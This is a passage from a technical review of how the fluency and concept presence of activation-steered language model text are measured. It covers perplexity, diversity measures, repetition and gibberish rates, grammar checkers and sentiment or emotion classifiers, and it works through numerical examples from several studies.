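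The perplexity ratio of 1.15 was an average over very different outputs. Loops lower perplexity, so the outputs that did not loop had probably become much less predictable, and the two changes partly cancelled out. The average therefore doesn't show that most outputs became slightly less fluent, which is how a ratio of 1.15 would normally be read.

Pletenev rescored every setting with a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, because the original scorer was the steered model with steering turned off, which might have given low loss to its own common phrases. The ratio at 0.6 was 1.13, almost the same as before. The low loss of a loop comes from the text itself, so the scores from both models were misleading in the same way.

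The ratios below 1 at milder strengths have a different cause. Pletenev attributes them to blander writing: steering towards formality or complexity moved the text towards generic phrases that already had a high probability under the model. Taken at face value, a ratio of 0.72 would mean that steering had made the text more fluent than the model's normal writing.

To avoid that reading, Pletenev used a two-sided measure of distortion,

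d = | ln(steered perplexity / unsteered perplexity) |

which counts a fall in perplexity as just as much of a change as a rise. Halving perplexity and doubling it both give d = 0.69. This is an improvement on treating every fall as a gain, but it does not detect loops. In the table, the setting with the loops has a distortion of 0.14, less than half that of the milder setting at 0.4. As steering gets stronger, perplexity first falls and then rises, and on the way back up it passes through values that look normal.

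Pletenev therefore added a rule that does not depend on perplexity. It excludes a setting if more than 5% of its completions are empty or have fewer than half of their 4-grams unique, where a 4-gram is a run of four consecutive words. For example, a 100-word text has 97 4-grams. If the first 40 words are normal and the other 60 repeat a four-word phrase, the 4-grams that start in the normal part are all different and the loop adds only 4 more. That makes 44 different 4-grams out of 97, or 45%, so the text counts as collapsed. If the loop starts after 60 words instead, the share is 64 of 97, or 66%, and the text passes, so the rule misses texts that start looping late.

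On Qwen, the rule removed formality at 0.6 and complexity at 0.8. On Llama, it removed no further settings, because another rule had already dropped every setting with a perplexity ratio above 10. With the 5% threshold, a setting could still pass if up to 30 of its 600 completions were loops or blanks.

Jeong saw the same kind of collapse when steering towards emotions. The table shows the perplexity of each model's output at a weak steering strength and at ten times that strength, along with Jeong's description of the output at the higher strength.

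| Model | Weak steering | Strong steering | Ratio | Strong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | Coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, instruction-tuned | 47.5 | 41.4 | 0.9 | Coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | 0.6 | Repetitive |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | 0.3 | Repetitive |
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | 1.7 | Coherent |
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | 125 | Incoherent |

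The repetitive outputs included strings such as "contentment contentment". The ratio separates only the incoherent outputs from the rest, although Jeong presents it as a way to separate coherent, repetitive and incoherent text. A model whose output Jeong classed as coherent has the lowest ratio in the table, and the two repetitive models lie between the two coherent Gemma-2 models. The ratios alone therefore don't show which models had collapsed into repetition.

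*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) notes that looping text from unsteered models also had "surprisingly low" perplexity, and warns against relying on perplexity alone to find it.

### Good text with high perplexity

Good text can also get high perplexity, because good writers often choose words that are hard to predict. Compare "The sea was very calm" with "The sea lay like poured tin". Many readers would prefer the second, but a scoring model will probably give "lay", "poured" and "tin" much lower probabilities than the words of the first.

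A few rare words can nearly triple a text's perplexity. If all 20 tokens of a text have a loss of 2.0, its perplexity is 7.4. Replacing three of them with rarer words that have a loss of 9.0 each raises the total loss from 40 to 61 and the perplexity to 21.1.

Holtzman and colleagues found that the model gave human text a much lower probability per token than the text beam search found. This ruled out the possibility that human text is the most probable text and beam search fails to find it. Human writing rarely stays predictable for many words in a row. They suggest that this is a basic property of language, and cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in conversation avoid stating the obvious. If Holtzman and colleagues are right, larger models with the same training objective will still give the highest probability to dull text.

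Welleck and colleagues found that a set of human texts contained 18,900 different tokens, but their model's most probable next tokens at each position in those texts included only 11,600. The model overused common tokens and rarely ranked an uncommon one as most probable. Earlier work had linked this pattern to readers finding such text dull, since rare words can make writing more specific.

In steered text, an apt but unexpected mention of the target concept raises perplexity, as a nonsensical word would, while clichés lower it. These errors in both directions make it less surprising that perplexity did not track judged fluency in the experiments by Macocco and colleagues.

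### Mistakes that disappear in the average

Perplexity can also be low when a model is wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for copying a string of zeros and ones, a task with a clear right answer. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, with most of the usual ways of encoding a token's position.

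Suppose such a model can correctly and confidently copy every prefix of some infinite string. Then, by the theorem, for every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though its perplexity on that string is almost as low.

This second string is the first with one bit flipped. In a long input, changing one token hardly affects the model's output probabilities, a result that Veličković and colleagues take from earlier work. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That bit has a high loss, but perplexity depends on the average loss over the whole string. If 999 bits each have a loss of 0.001 and the wrong one has a loss of 10, the average is 0.011 and the perplexity is 1.011, close to the minimum of 1.

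Veličković and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B on two strings, one made up entirely of zeros and the other of zeros ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of correctly copying the string that ended in a one fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings got closer. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

Perplexity can also favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose one model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8. Its perplexity on the correct answers is 1.65. A second model is right on 85% but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is higher, at 2.01, because whenever it is wrong it has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.01. In an experiment on whether a string contains an odd number of ones, lower perplexity went with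 higher accuracy on strings of the lengths used in training, but with lower accuracy on much longer strings.

The theorem is about how averaging hides wrong predictions on strings of bits, so it doesn't address fluency. But averaging hides mistakes in prose too, since one garbled word barely changes the perplexity of a long answer.

### When high perplexity is a useful warning

Perplexity is best at detecting word salad, text in which the words have little to do with each other. Each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, so nearly every token has a high loss and the average is high too. When Pletenev steered Qwen in a random direction, the perplexity ratio was 1.46 at a strength of 0.2, 5,834 at 0.4 and 3,549 at 0.8. Better vocabulary could not plausibly produce ratios in the thousands. Llama's ratios rose more slowly, reaching 1.98, 13.8 and 86.9 at strengths of 0.4, 0.6 and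 0.8.

Other studies also found high perplexity in incoherent text. In Jeong's study, incoherent outputs had perplexities of roughly 960 to 1,870, and some of the Qwen models' English text switched to Chinese partway through. *Angular Steering* compares two ways of choosing the plane in which to rotate a model's activations. One gave higher and more erratic perplexity, and the researchers found frequent gibberish when they read its output.

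Perplexity can find damage that a search for loops misses. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three directions at once in a small Qwen model, all associated with talk about minds and wonder. When they asked for a soup recipe, some outputs kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes, under headings such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Rules that look for repeated words and very short outputs flagged only 4.2% of the texts, but the average loss under the unsteered model was 4.4 times its normal value. If the normal loss were 0.5, perplexity would rise from 1.6 to 9.0.

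Xu and colleagues found that even random tokens become predictable when they repeat. Gibberish therefore keeps a high perplexity only while it keeps changing, and a model that repeats the same nonsense can get a low score.

High perplexity also doesn't show whether anything is wrong with the text, or what. In another of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, steering replaced the model's usual statement that it has no feelings with contemplative passages about the nature of thought. The average loss was 6.8 times its normal value. Most of those outputs went on to repeat the same few phrases, but 12 of the 96 were varied and free of repeated phrases, and an average over all 96 doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

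## Measures of repetition, vocabulary and grammar

Text that loops can have lower perplexity than good prose, but it uses few different words, so counting distinct words is the simplest way to find it. Other quick measures detect gibberish or grammatical errors, or compare how often steered and unsteered texts use nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

### Type-token ratio and distinct-n

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. "Token" has its linguistic meaning here, one occurrence of a word, not a unit of a language model's vocabulary. Distinct-n applies the same calculation to n-grams. Distinct-2, for example, is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs.

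The carrot loop that Macocco and colleagues quote is ten words long. Two passes through it make 20 words, but only six different ones: "if", "you", "are", "a", "carrot" and "then". The type-token ratio is 6/20, or 0.30. Of the 19 pairs, 7 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.37. Here is an invented sentence of the same length:

> The carrots in the cellar stayed crisp until March because we had packed them in a box of damp sand.

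Only "the" and "in" occur twice, and no pair does.

| Text | Words | Type-token ratio | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Loop, two passes | 20 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Loop, ten passes | 100 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Normal writing often repeats words such as "the" and "of", which lowers the type-token ratio, but it repeats word pairs much less often. Distinct-2 is therefore close to 1 for most text that isn't looping, so it detects loops well but ranks fluent texts poorly.

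Macocco and colleagues computed the type-token ratio of each text and averaged the results. The ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency, far better than perplexity. Much of this correlation arose because steered models repeated the target word, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio will be sensitive enough for future methods that damage text more subtly.

Some studies instead use entropy, which is high when a text spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary. Diallo and colleagues computed it from word frequencies. By their formula, two passes of the carrot loop have an entropy of 2.5 bits, and the sentence about the cellar has an entropy of 4.1 bits.

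Entropy can miss obvious damage. In research on knowledge editing, the usual "fluency" score is a weighted sum of the entropies of word pairs and triples. Qi and colleagues show two answers to a question about the head of the US government. One names the president immediately and scores 538.34. The other restates the question three times first and scores 538.89, because each restatement changes a few words and so creates new pairs and triples. In a second example, an answer that drifts into Java code scores 572.03, while an ordinary answer scores 527.31, because the code adds unfamiliar combinations. Their perplexity ratio did separate the good answers from the bad ones. The good answer had a ratio of 6 and the bad one 52 in the first example, and 3 and 40 in the second.

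### Why texts must have the same length

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, even if the writing stays equally varied. If the first 100 words of an essay include 65 different words and the next 100 add 35 new ones, the ratio drops from 0.65 to 0.50 because common words recur. Entropy tends to rise with length, since a longer text has room for more different words.

Steering often changes how much a model writes. Zheng and colleagues compared three steering methods whose outputs had average lengths of 43, 104 and 131. The method with the shortest outputs would have an unfair advantage on the type-token ratio.

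The usual remedy is to cut all the texts to the same number of words. Macocco and colleagues generated at most 100 tokens per text and found that the relative differences hardly changed at 300. But a cut at 50 words hides a loop that starts at word 60. Another option is to compute the ratio for every run of 50 consecutive words and report the lowest value as well as the average. Texts too short for either method need a separate count, because stopping early may itself be a steering failure.

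### Harmless repetition and varied nonsense

Lists, recipes and songs with a chorus repeat themselves for good reason. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) measured repetition in short texts that explain a model's prediction, such as why it rated a loan applicant a good risk. Some explanations came from templates that list the most important feature, then the second most important, and so on. Across six datasets, the template explanations had an average distinct-2 between 0.56 and 0.63 and an average type-token ratio between 0.35 and 0.45. Explanations that a language model wrote freely mostly had a distinct-2 above 0.9.

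Cedro and Martens wanted explanations that read like a story, so a low score for a template suited their purpose. The same score would be too low as a measure of fluency, because the template text is dull but grammatical. If steering leads a model to answer in lists, its diversity scores can fall with no loss of fluency.

Nonsense can also score well if it is varied. Cedro and Martens wrote an explanation made of empty statements, such as "the result is the outcome". Its distinct-2 was 0.94, compared with 0.92 for a real explanation, and its type-token ratio was 0.58, compared with 0.64. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would score nearly 1 on both measures. Perplexity would detect the random words but not the empty statements, which had a perplexity of 17.4, compared with 15.1 for the real explanation.

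### The Fluency-Diversity Rate

Repetition lowers both perplexity and distinct-2, while word salad raises both. Cedro and Martens therefore combine them in one score:

Fluency-Diversity Rate = (distinct-2)² / ln(perplexity)

The denominator is the cross-entropy, or average loss per token. Squaring distinct-2 penalizes repetition more steeply, so a text in which half the pairs are different gets a quarter of the score it would have with no repeats. In one example, a list-like explanation had a perplexity of 4.65 and a story-like one had 15.10. Their distinct-2 values were 0.62 and 0.92, which gave scores of 0.25 for the list and 0.31 for the story. Perplexity alone would have ranked the list higher.

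The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Text | Distinct-2 | Perplexity | Fluency-Diversity Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.9 | 20 | 0.27 |
| Loop | 0.1 | 2 | 0.014 |
| Loop that is almost perfectly predictable | 0.02 | 1.001 | 0.40 |

The ordinary text scores well above the first loop but below the second, which is more repetitive. As perplexity approaches 1, its logarithm approaches 0, and dividing by it gives a high score to text with almost no diversity. Cedro and Martens note that the formula is undefined at a perplexity of exactly 1, but do not expect this in open-ended text.

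They are probably right if the scoring model starts from the first word and has not already seen the repeated phrase. If a text has N words with one token each, D different pairs and a total loss of L, its score is roughly D² / (N × L). Continuing a loop increases N but adds no new pairs, and L cannot shrink, so the score falls. For the loop in the previous section, which followed 20 ordinary tokens, the score drops from 0.33 before the loop starts to 0.06 after 80 looping tokens.

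The failure occurs when the phrase is already in the scoring model's context. For example, a 20-word phrase might repeat until the text is 1,000 words long, with a loss of 3.0 per word in the first pass and 0.001 per word after that. Scored from the beginning, the text has a perplexity of 1.06 and a Fluency-Diversity Rate of about 0.007. If a researcher scores only the last 980 words and gives the first 20 as context, the perplexity is 1.001 and the rate is about 0.4. The failure can also occur when the prompt contains the phrase and is included in the scoring model's input. Requiring a minimum distinct-2 value before computing the score would prevent this.

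Two other weaknesses are more likely to matter in ordinary use. The formula gives predictable writing higher scores, so a string of varied clichés with a distinct-2 of 0.9 and a perplexity of 5 would get 0.50, nearly twice the score of the ordinary text in the table. It also fails to detect the empty statements, whose published distinct-2 and perplexity give a score of 0.31, the same as for the real explanation.

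Cedro and Martens also measure how much perplexity rises after shuffling the sentences, on the theory that order matters more in connected writing. Perplexity rose by 52% for the story-like example and 40% for the list, but the measure was inconsistent over whole datasets. On one about criminal reoffending, the average rise was 15% for template explanations and 13% for one of the methods designed to produce narratives.

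### Repetition and gibberish rates

An average diversity score can hide a few collapsed texts among many good ones, so some studies report the share of texts that fail a test. "Repetition rate" can mean either the share of n-grams within a text that are repeats, which is 1 minus distinct-n, or the share of texts that count as repetitive under some rule, such as Pletenev's threshold for unique 4-grams. A rate of 15% could describe slight repetition in every text or severe loops in about one text in seven.

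*Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering models towards particular languages, flags a text as gibberish if it meets any of five conditions, including a high rate of repeated n-grams, a burst of corrupted characters and a sharp fall in average log probability. Using several conditions can catch both loops and word salad, but it also raises the rate of false alarms. If each of five independent tests wrongly flagged 2% of good texts, the combined rule would flag 9.6% of them.

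A judge model can instead decide whether a response is degenerate. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters reads each request and response and chooses from a list of labels, one of which is for "degenerate, repetitive, or incoherent output". A program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters that stand for the labels, which takes less computation than generating a written rating. On 45,200 responses to harmful requests, the judge's label for compliance agreed well with an established harm classifier (kappa of 0.74), but this is not evidence that the judge recognises gibberish equally well.

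*LLM Self-Recognition* uses a smaller tool, a classifier trained to sort text into low, medium and high quality. The score is

quality = 0.5 × P(medium) + P(high)

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to each class. A score of 0.5 can mean that the classifier is sure the text is mediocre, or that it is torn between excellent and terrible. On a task of completing news articles, the score rose by 3.82% after steering, which the paper itself calls surprising.

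Repetition and gibberish rates can rank steering methods in different orders. Zheng and colleagues report both rates for three methods of steering towards human values. One method takes the steering direction from the main axis of variation between contrasting examples, and another takes it from a difference of averages. The third adjusts the steering strength for each input until a small classifier detects the value in the activations.

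| Method | Average length | Repetition | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength adjusted for each input | 131.1 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Main axis of variation | 103.6 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Difference of averages | 43.1 | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The first method's outputs contain the least gibberish, so Zheng and colleagues describe them as the cleanest, but they are also the most repetitive. The second method's outputs have almost no repetition but nearly ten times as much gibberish. Reporting only one of these rates could make either method look better, depending on which rate was chosen.

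*Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steers models that fill in a text gradually instead of writing it from left to right, computed distinct-2 and a repetition rate but left them out of its main results as too shallow. It relied on perplexity and a judge model's fluency rating instead. Distinct-2 and repetition rate are shallow, but almost any repetitive loop would pass the paper's perplexity limit of 100, so only the judge could detect it.

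### Grammar checkers and parts of speech

A rule-based grammar checker looks for specific errors, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used LanguageTool, which has thousands of rules for grammar, typing errors and capital letters. They steered four models towards ten topics, including yoga, coffee and snow, and generated 30 tokens at a time. They compared the number of errors in each output with a coherence rating from a Llama 3 model.

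| Steered model | Correlation between errors and coherence |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.96 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.86 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.78 |

Outputs with more errors got lower coherence ratings in all four models. (The exact figure for Gemma is doubtful, because the paper also gives its r² as 0.75, while the square of −0.78 is 0.61.)

These correlations are high, but Bhalla and colleagues warn that the number of errors does not show whether a text is relevant to the prompt. Their coherence rating was meant to cover relevance as well as grammar, so its close match with error counts suggests that the two qualities usually got worse together. They tested steering from weak to very strong, and strong steering tends to damage both. Mild steering may well produce more texts like the advice about storing carrots, which is free of errors but irrelevant.

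The judge's ratings were also imperfect. The judge gave a coherence rating of 5 both to a steered Gemma output that ended by repeating "initially" over and over and to a readable one about practising yoga for seven years. A grammar checker can catch a doubled word but may miss a longer loop. Another steered output repeated "the one and only" until it reached the length limit, and each repeat is correct English.

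Length affects error counts too. Studies with outputs of different lengths should report errors per 100 words and remove any sentence that the token limit cut off. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) told its human raters to ignore unfinished endings.

Part-of-speech measures look for a change in style instead of errors. A program called a tagger labels every word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Macocco and colleagues tagged the steered and unsteered texts and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of proportions. Suppose nouns make up 25% of the unsteered text, verbs 20% and everything else 55%, and steering changes these to 45%, 10% and 45%. The divergence of the steered proportions from the unsteered ones is

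0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.55) = 0.105

It would be 0 if the proportions had stayed the same.

In their experiments, outputs with higher divergence contained more of the target concept and were less relevant to the prompt. They attribute this to collapsed outputs that repeated the concept's name and so had an abnormal mix of word types. But the measure ignores word order, so scrambling every sentence would leave the proportions of word types almost the same. A harmless shift from storytelling to description would change them.

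Grammar and part-of-speech measures are least useful when the steering target is a grammatical feature. If a researcher steers a model towards using more commas, a text full of commas could mean that the steering worked or that it damaged the text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* excluded punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of", from its human study because successful steering towards them looks the same as damage.

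### When every output is similar

All these measures except the part-of-speech comparison can be computed on one text at a time, but then they cannot show that a model gives nearly the same answer to every prompt. If a steered model answered ten different prompts with the sentence about carrots in the cellar, each answer would have a distinct-2 of 1.00, but the ten answers together would have only 19 different pairs out of 190, a distinct-2 of 0.10.

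That count detects repetition only if the model reuses the same words. To measure similarity in meaning, Macocco and colleagues computed an embedding of each text and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts from the same model, steering method and concept. The average rose with concept presence, partly because texts about carrots inevitably resemble one another, even when they are all good. A fairer baseline is the similarity among texts that the unsteered model writes when asked to mention carrots.

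MAUVE (Pillutla et al., 2021) compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones. It clusters the embeddings of both and measures how differently the two collections are spread over the clusters. A model that always wrote the same thing would fill only a few clusters and score badly.

Suitable human texts are hard to find for evaluating steering. Comparison with a general collection would penalise a model for successfully writing about carrots in every answer. Macocco and colleagues rejected MAUVE because a fair reference would have to cover each concept in all the contexts and styles a steered model might use. Their experiments had 60 concepts and 100 prompts, so even one human text per combination would have required 6,000 texts. Machine-written references would be easier to produce, but the score would then measure how closely the steered text resembles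 another model's writing.

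## Sentiment and emotion classifiers

A varied, grammatical text can still lack the intended feeling, so studies of sentiment and emotion need a separate score for concept presence. Most use either a trained classifier, which gives each label a probability, or a word list, which gives each word a rating. Both depend heavily on emotional vocabulary, which strong steering produces in abundance even when the sentences don't make sense.

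### How a trained classifier scores a text

A typical classifier is a small language model with an extra output layer. Its layers combine the text's tokens into one list of numbers for the whole text. For each label, the output layer multiplies those numbers by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a score, z. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(label k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

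If the scores are 3 for joy, 1 for sadness and 0 for anger, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Apart from rounding, they always add up to 1, so one emotion's probability can rise only if another's falls.

Researchers train the classifier on texts that people have labelled. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the classifier usually gives the correct label a high probability.

### How a word list scores a text

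C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert released VADER, a widely used word-list scorer, in 2014. They designed it for short social media posts. Its list gives about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons a rating between −4 and 4, each an average over ten people. "Good" has a rating of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. VADER scores a text in three steps:

1. It looks up every word and ignores those that are not on the list.
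2. It adjusts the ratings for context. For example, "very" just before a positive word adds 0.293, and a negation such as "not" up to three words earlier multiplies the rating by −0.74.
3. It adds up the ratings to get a total, s, and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15).

"The food was good" therefore scores 1.9 / √(1.9² + 15), or 0.44, which is not a probability. The score is 0.49 with "very good" and −0.34 with "not good".

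### Probability is not intensity

In a training set with only two labels, "I liked the hotel" and "That was the happiest week of my life" are both positive, so a good classifier should give both a probability close to 1. The second sentence is much more positive, but training doesn't reward the classifier for separating the two.

The formula also compresses differences near the top. With two labels, the probability of "positive" depends only on the difference between the two scores:

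| Score for "positive" minus score for "negative" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.982 |
| 6 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.9997 |

Suppose stronger steering raises every text's logit difference from 4 to 8. The average probability rises by only 0.018. If just one text in 50 flips from 0.99 to 0.01, the average falls by about 0.02, which cancels the gain. Once most texts are clearly positive, the average is close to the fraction of texts the classifier labels positive, and it barely reflects how positive they are.

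Researchers could instead average the score differences, which do not level off. But a larger difference mainly means more evidence for the label, and a long, mildly positive review can contain as much evidence as a short, very positive one.

VADER's ratings do measure intensity, since "great" counts for more than "good", but its total levels off too. A text that contains "good" once and no other listed word scores 0.44. With five uses it scores 0.93, with ten 0.98 and with twenty 0.99. VADER doesn't divide the total by the length of the text, so a long text with somewhat more positive words than negative ones can score higher than a short, very positive text.

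*Steering Without Breaking* uses classifier confidence to measure how strongly a text expresses its target. Constant steering of the model DREAM raised average confidence from 30.8% to 99.5% but lowered a judge model's fluency rating from 3.75 to 2.05 out of 5. An older steering method reached 95.5% confidence with a fluency of 2.96. All these figures are averages over sentiment, topic and style. The extra four points of confidence from constant steering may mean that a few more texts expressed the target, but they are weak evidence that the typical text expressed it more strongly.

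The paper's choice of steering strengths makes this more serious. For each method, it selected the strength with the highest classifier confidence among those that passed its limits on perplexity and fluency. When confidence is already near 99%, that rule will select a strength that raises it by a fraction of a point, even if the text is much less fluent.

### Human ratings of six emotions

Diallo and colleagues had 190 participants rate text steered towards six emotions at eight strengths, and scored the same texts with an emotion classifier. They computed their steering directions, which they call style vectors, from Reddit comments sorted by emotion. The steered model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to compare coffee with tea, and the participants gave over 7,000 ratings of its answers.

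The classifier was a version of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model. On a balanced test set it chose the right emotion 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. The table shows how the human and classifier scores for each target emotion changed between no steering and the highest strength, 0.35. The last column is the Pearson correlation between the human and classifier scores, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line.

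| Target emotion | Human rating (0 to 7) | Classifier score (0 to 1) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 to 4.86 | about 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1.0 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 to 4.80 | about 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1.0 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 to 3.54 | up to about 0.6 | 0.971 |
| Joy | 2.57 to 3.83 | about 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1.0 | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.91 to 3.10 | about 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 to 1.18 | little change | 0.157 |

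The average correlation is 0.776. The abstract presents this as agreement about text quality, but it is the average of the six emotion correlations.

Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one average per strength. Any quantity that rises steadily with strength would therefore correlate well. The steering strength itself, which can be known without reading the texts, correlates with the published human averages at 0.97 for disgust and fear, 0.98 for sadness, 0.80 for joy and 0.96 for anger. The classifier did slightly better than that for disgust and joy, about the same for fear and sadness, and much worse for anger. The study therefore supports using the classifier to check whether an emotion increases with strength, but it doesn't show that the classifier can identify the more fearful of two texts at the same strength.

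People already saw some joy in the unsteered texts, while the classifier's joy score was low. Diallo and colleagues plotted both scores on one chart, with 7 on the human scale level with 1 on the classifier's. The classifier's curve climbed faster and crossed the human one at a steering strength of about 0.25, where the average human rating was 4.28. The exact crossing point means little, because a rating of 7 and a probability of 1 are not equivalent. No average human rating went above 5 for any emotion, whereas the classifier came close to its maximum for three of them.

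As steering strength increased from 0.30 to 0.35, the human rating for joy fell from 4.63 to 3.83, but the classifier's score ended near the top of its scale. A researcher using only the classifier would have had no reason to stop at 0.30.

Disgust had the highest correlation, but a high concept score can still accompany text that is hard to understand. At a strength of 0.35, the classifier gave disgust a probability close to 1, while readers' average comprehensibility rating had fallen from 5.83 to 2.77 out of 7.

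The classifier's anger score peaked at a strength of 0.20 and never went far above 0.2, while the human rating kept rising until a strength of 0.30. One passage in the paper states that people perceived less anger than the classifier's scores indicated, but this conflicts with the paper's own figures. A human rating of 3.10 out of 7 is 0.44 of the scale, more than twice the classifier's final score.

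Steering towards anger instead raised the classifier's disgust score from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5. Readers also noticed more disgust in these texts, with their average disgust rating rising from 0.70 to 2.68, but they saw more anger too. They could report both because they rated each emotion on its own scale. The classifier had to divide a total probability of 1 among all the emotions, so a text that expressed both anger and disgust could not get a high score for both.

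The texts themselves may have contributed. One answer steered towards anger describes a family in the 1980s whose children are "forced to wear the same clothes every day" and whose father spends the evening drinking beer. Many readers would sense resentment in this, but it contains no openly angry language.

The low correlation for surprise is weak evidence against the classifier. Steering barely changed the amount of surprise, so the two scores had little variation to correlate. The human raters also disagreed with one another. The average of ten raters had a reliability of 0.28 for surprise and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the other five emotions, where 1 means perfect consistency. Single raters were much less reliable, at 0.24 to 0.43 for those five emotions, so comparing a classifier with one person's ratings would make the classifier look worse than it is.

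### Classifiers and judge models on single sentences

A test on individual texts is harder, because errors cannot cancel out. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports such a test on 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Another language model wrote the sentences to cover a range of levels. Ten people rated each sentence in the sentiment set and fifteen rated each one in the toxicity set, on scales from 1 to 7.

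They compared these human averages with four common scorers. VADER and TextBlob rate sentiment with word lists and rules. Detoxify and Perspective are trained toxicity classifiers. They also tested 120 judge designs on each task, one for each combination of ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. They converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale.

| Scorer | Task | Average bias, ignoring direction | Average error per sentence |
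|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | Sentiment | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| TextBlob | Sentiment | 0.02 | 1.46 |
| Judge models | Sentiment | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Detoxify | Toxicity | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Perspective | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Judge models | Toxicity | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Bias is the average difference from the human ratings, so positive and negative errors cancel out. If a scorer rates one sentence 1.5 points too high and another 1.5 points too low, its bias is 0 but its average error is 1.5. The word lists had almost no bias, but their score for a typical sentence was more than a point away from the human rating. Only 3% of the judge designs for sentiment had an average error above 0.5, so almost any judge would have been more accurate than VADER.

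A classifier with a small bias on a balanced set of sentences may have a larger bias on steered text. Steering pushes the vocabulary in one direction, so a classifier that gives too much weight to emotional words will make most of its errors in that direction too. Averaging over thousands of steered texts would not remove these errors.

Detoxify and Perspective both rated the sentences as less toxic than people did. The conversion to a common scale probably accounts for part of the gap. Perspective's score is the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic, so a mildly rude sentence can correctly score near 0. The conversion turns that score into a rating near 1, while people might rate the sentence 2 or 3. The scorers may rank sentences better than their errors suggest. The test also used ordinary sentences, and toxicity classifiers make other errors on text from detoxified models.

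### Negation, sarcasm and mixed feelings

VADER's rules handle simple negation, but only when the negating word is within three words of the word it negates. "I would not say that the film was good" scores 0.44, the same as "The film was good", because "not" is too far from "good". When the rule applies, it can overcorrect. "Not terrible" scores 0.37, nearly as much as "good", though most people would take it as faint praise.

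A trained classifier processes the whole sentence, so it can learn that a distant "not" reverses the meaning. Whether it does depends on its training data. A classifier trained on short reviews may have had few examples of negation across a long clause, and a chat model's answers contain many long clauses.

Sarcasm is harder because the words are positive. VADER gives "Great, another three hours in this queue" a score of 0.62. A reader knows that queues are unpleasant and reverses the meaning, but VADER's word list doesn't include that knowledge. A trained classifier may have learned some of it from sarcastic examples, if the people who labelled them recognised the sarcasm. Sarcasm is a natural way to express anger and contempt, so successfully steering towards either could move the sentiment score in the wrong direction.

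Mixed sentiment produces a score in the middle. VADER gives "The food was great. The service was horrible." a score of 0.15, close to the 0 it gives neutral text. If "but" joins the two halves, VADER halves the ratings before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5, so the score drops to −0.49. That rule fits many reviews, where the writer's main point comes last, but it lowers the score here even though both versions praise the food equally. A classifier with only "positive" and "negative" labels has the same difficulty, because a probability of 0.5 can mean that the text is mixed, neutral or hard for the classifier to label.

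A sentence can express a feeling without using any emotional words. "She walked out before the second act" contains no word on VADER's list, so VADER scores it 0.

### Emotional words without sense

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested automatic scorers on text that strong steering had damaged. They steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The strengths ran from −5 to 5, where a negative strength pushes the text away from the target. They used more than one scorer for every property:

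| Property | Scorers |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | VADER, and a BERT model trained to predict the star ratings of reviews |
| Toxicity | Toxic-BERT, and a classifier based on RoBERTa |
| Readability | A DistilBERT model with a score from −5 to 5, and a DeBERTa model that predicts a US school grade |
| Topic | Three measures based on words associated with the topic |

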